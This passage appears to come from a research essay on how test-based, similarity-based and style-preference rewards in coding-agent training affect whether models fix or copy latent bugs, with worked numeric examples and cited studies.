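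A demanding test can also reward better work. In MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the issue was about arrays with no dimensions, and the test also included the plain number 5. One auditing model judged that this went beyond the issue. The other replied that the cause identified in the issue affects both, so a patch that handles only arrays fixes only half the bug.

### Tests that hold existing behaviour in place

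Pass-to-pass tests protect old behaviour even when it is wrong, so they discourage a model from correcting it. Suppose an agent fixing an unrelated issue also repairs `last_rows`. The repair earns no reward unless the requested fix depends on it, and the agent loses the entire reward if an old test expects `last_rows` to return the whole list at n = 0.

This follows from the reward rule, not from a measurement, and the pressure is probably weak. If 2% of such repairs break an old test, an agent that would otherwise pass 60% of the time passes 58.8% when it makes the repair. With eight attempts per group and the repair in a fifth of them, the formula from the empty-input example gives a push of about 0.013 against repairing, compared with about 0.9 towards the tested check in that example.

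Zhang and colleagues found pass-to-pass tests that required the old behaviour in three SWE-Gym tasks. They looked for such tests only when a patch passed every fail-to-pass test but failed a pass-to-pass test, so they may have missed some. They studied only patches for the reported issue, so their results don't show how often models avoid other repairs.

Current agents don't seem especially cautious. In *SWE-CI*, most models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks, though they weren't allowed to run the tests. In the PreciseCoder experiment, training on tests alone made models more likely to edit code that was already correct, so any pressure to leave old code alone must have been weaker than the habit of always changing something.

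### Rewards for resembling the developers' patch

Running a large project's tests thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Some training methods avoid this by rewarding the model for patches similar to the developers' patch. Masud and colleagues give the example of SWE-RL, which replaces test results with a rule-based similarity score.

A reward of this kind can score two programs differently even when they pass the same tests, but it may favour either one. For example, a simple measure (not SWE-RL's formula) doubles the number of characters that two pieces of code share in the same order, then divides by their combined length, so identical code scores 1.

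| Model's code | Developers wrote `items[-n:]` | Developers wrote the zero check |
|---|---|---|
| `items[:n]` (wrong rows) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| `items[-n:]` (wrong only at zero) | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| `items[-n:] if n > 0 else []` (correct) | 0.54 | 1.00 |

If the developers' code has the fault at zero, the correct version gets the lowest similarity score of the three, below a program that returns the wrong rows almost every time. If it checks for zero, a similarity reward favours the correct version, even though tests with n = 1 and n = 3 don't. In a real patch of dozens of lines, one missing check would change the score much less.

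Rewarding similarity to the developers' fix therefore encourages the model to copy whatever they did, including safeguards that no test covers. It also penalises a correct fix that takes a different approach. In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, similarity was a useful guide on short, easy problems, where many correct answers look alike. Large projects offer more ways to solve the same problem, so this penalty is probably more serious there.

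### Preferences for code that fits the project

Developers can also train code models on preferences, which may come from people or from another model. Masud and colleagues describe an example for code completion, in which a model continues an unfinished file. The method behind aiXcoder-7B-v2 builds pairs of continuations from reference code and trains the model to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. The standard for a good continuation is therefore the code that programmers already wrote.

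Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a more explicit standard in *Learning to Commit*, where they used language models to judge which of two patches fits a project better. The judges considered whether each patch edited the right places, followed logic close to the developers' own, avoided redundant code and matched the project's style. Li and colleagues used the verdicts only for evaluation, but the same criteria could serve as a training reward.

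The effect of such a reward on latent defects depends on the tests. In the log example, the base model writes the faulty idiom three times as often as the correct version. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the reward for the faulty idiom because it matches the existing helper. With 1/β = 3, this multiplies the odds of the faulty idiom by e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the trained model writes about 5.5 faulty programs for every correct one.

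A test for n = 0 would change that. If only programs that pass can earn the bonus, the idiom gets no reward and the correct version leads by 6.7 to 1, as it did without a judge. If failing programs can earn the bonus too, the lead shrinks to about 3.7 to 1. Posterior-GRPO, a method in the survey by Masud and colleagues, uses the stricter rule and applies its preference reward, which is for good reasoning, only after the code has passed its tests. This protects tested behaviour, but the judge's preferences still decide what is rewarded where the tests don't check.

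### When convention and correctness conflict

A project's maintainers usually want patches to follow its conventions. Li and colleagues say that maintainers often reject working patches for ignoring local conventions or reimplementing something the project already has, but don't measure how often this happens.

Researchers tried to help Claude Opus 4.6 follow a project's conventions without training it. The agent attempted 24 past changes to the project, compared its attempts with what the developers had done, and wrote notes on the differences. In the most successful of four set-ups, the notes raised the average overlap between the files it edited and the files the developers edited from 61% to 80%. Its patches went from being 159% longer than the developers' to 69% longer. In another set-up, the notes made its patches slightly longer. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were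 only seven test tasks, but we would expect an agent that has learned which helpers already exist to write shorter patches.

Conventions can also include safeguards that the tests don't check. When similar code in OpenSC had a length check, GPT-5.6 Sol copied the check and wrote safe code. Rewarding the model for matching the existing style would have strengthened that habit. So would instructing it to follow that style, although this instruction made agents copy unsafe patterns more as well as safe ones.

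Much of what people mean by style, such as names and layout, doesn't affect correctness. But a reward for matching a project's existing code does harm when that code has a fault that no test reveals. A model rewarded for including the length check in one project would then be rewarded for omitting it in another. A judge could look for such faults before giving credit for style, but it could miss some. The coding agents that copied security bugs missed about 30% of them when asked to review their own code.

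Rewarding a model for reusing existing code may be safer than rewarding it for writing code that looks similar. In the log example, code that calls `last_rows` and code that repeats `log[-n:]` both follow the project's existing approach, and both return the wrong answer when `n` is zero. But if every caller uses the helper, a programmer can repair them all by changing one line.
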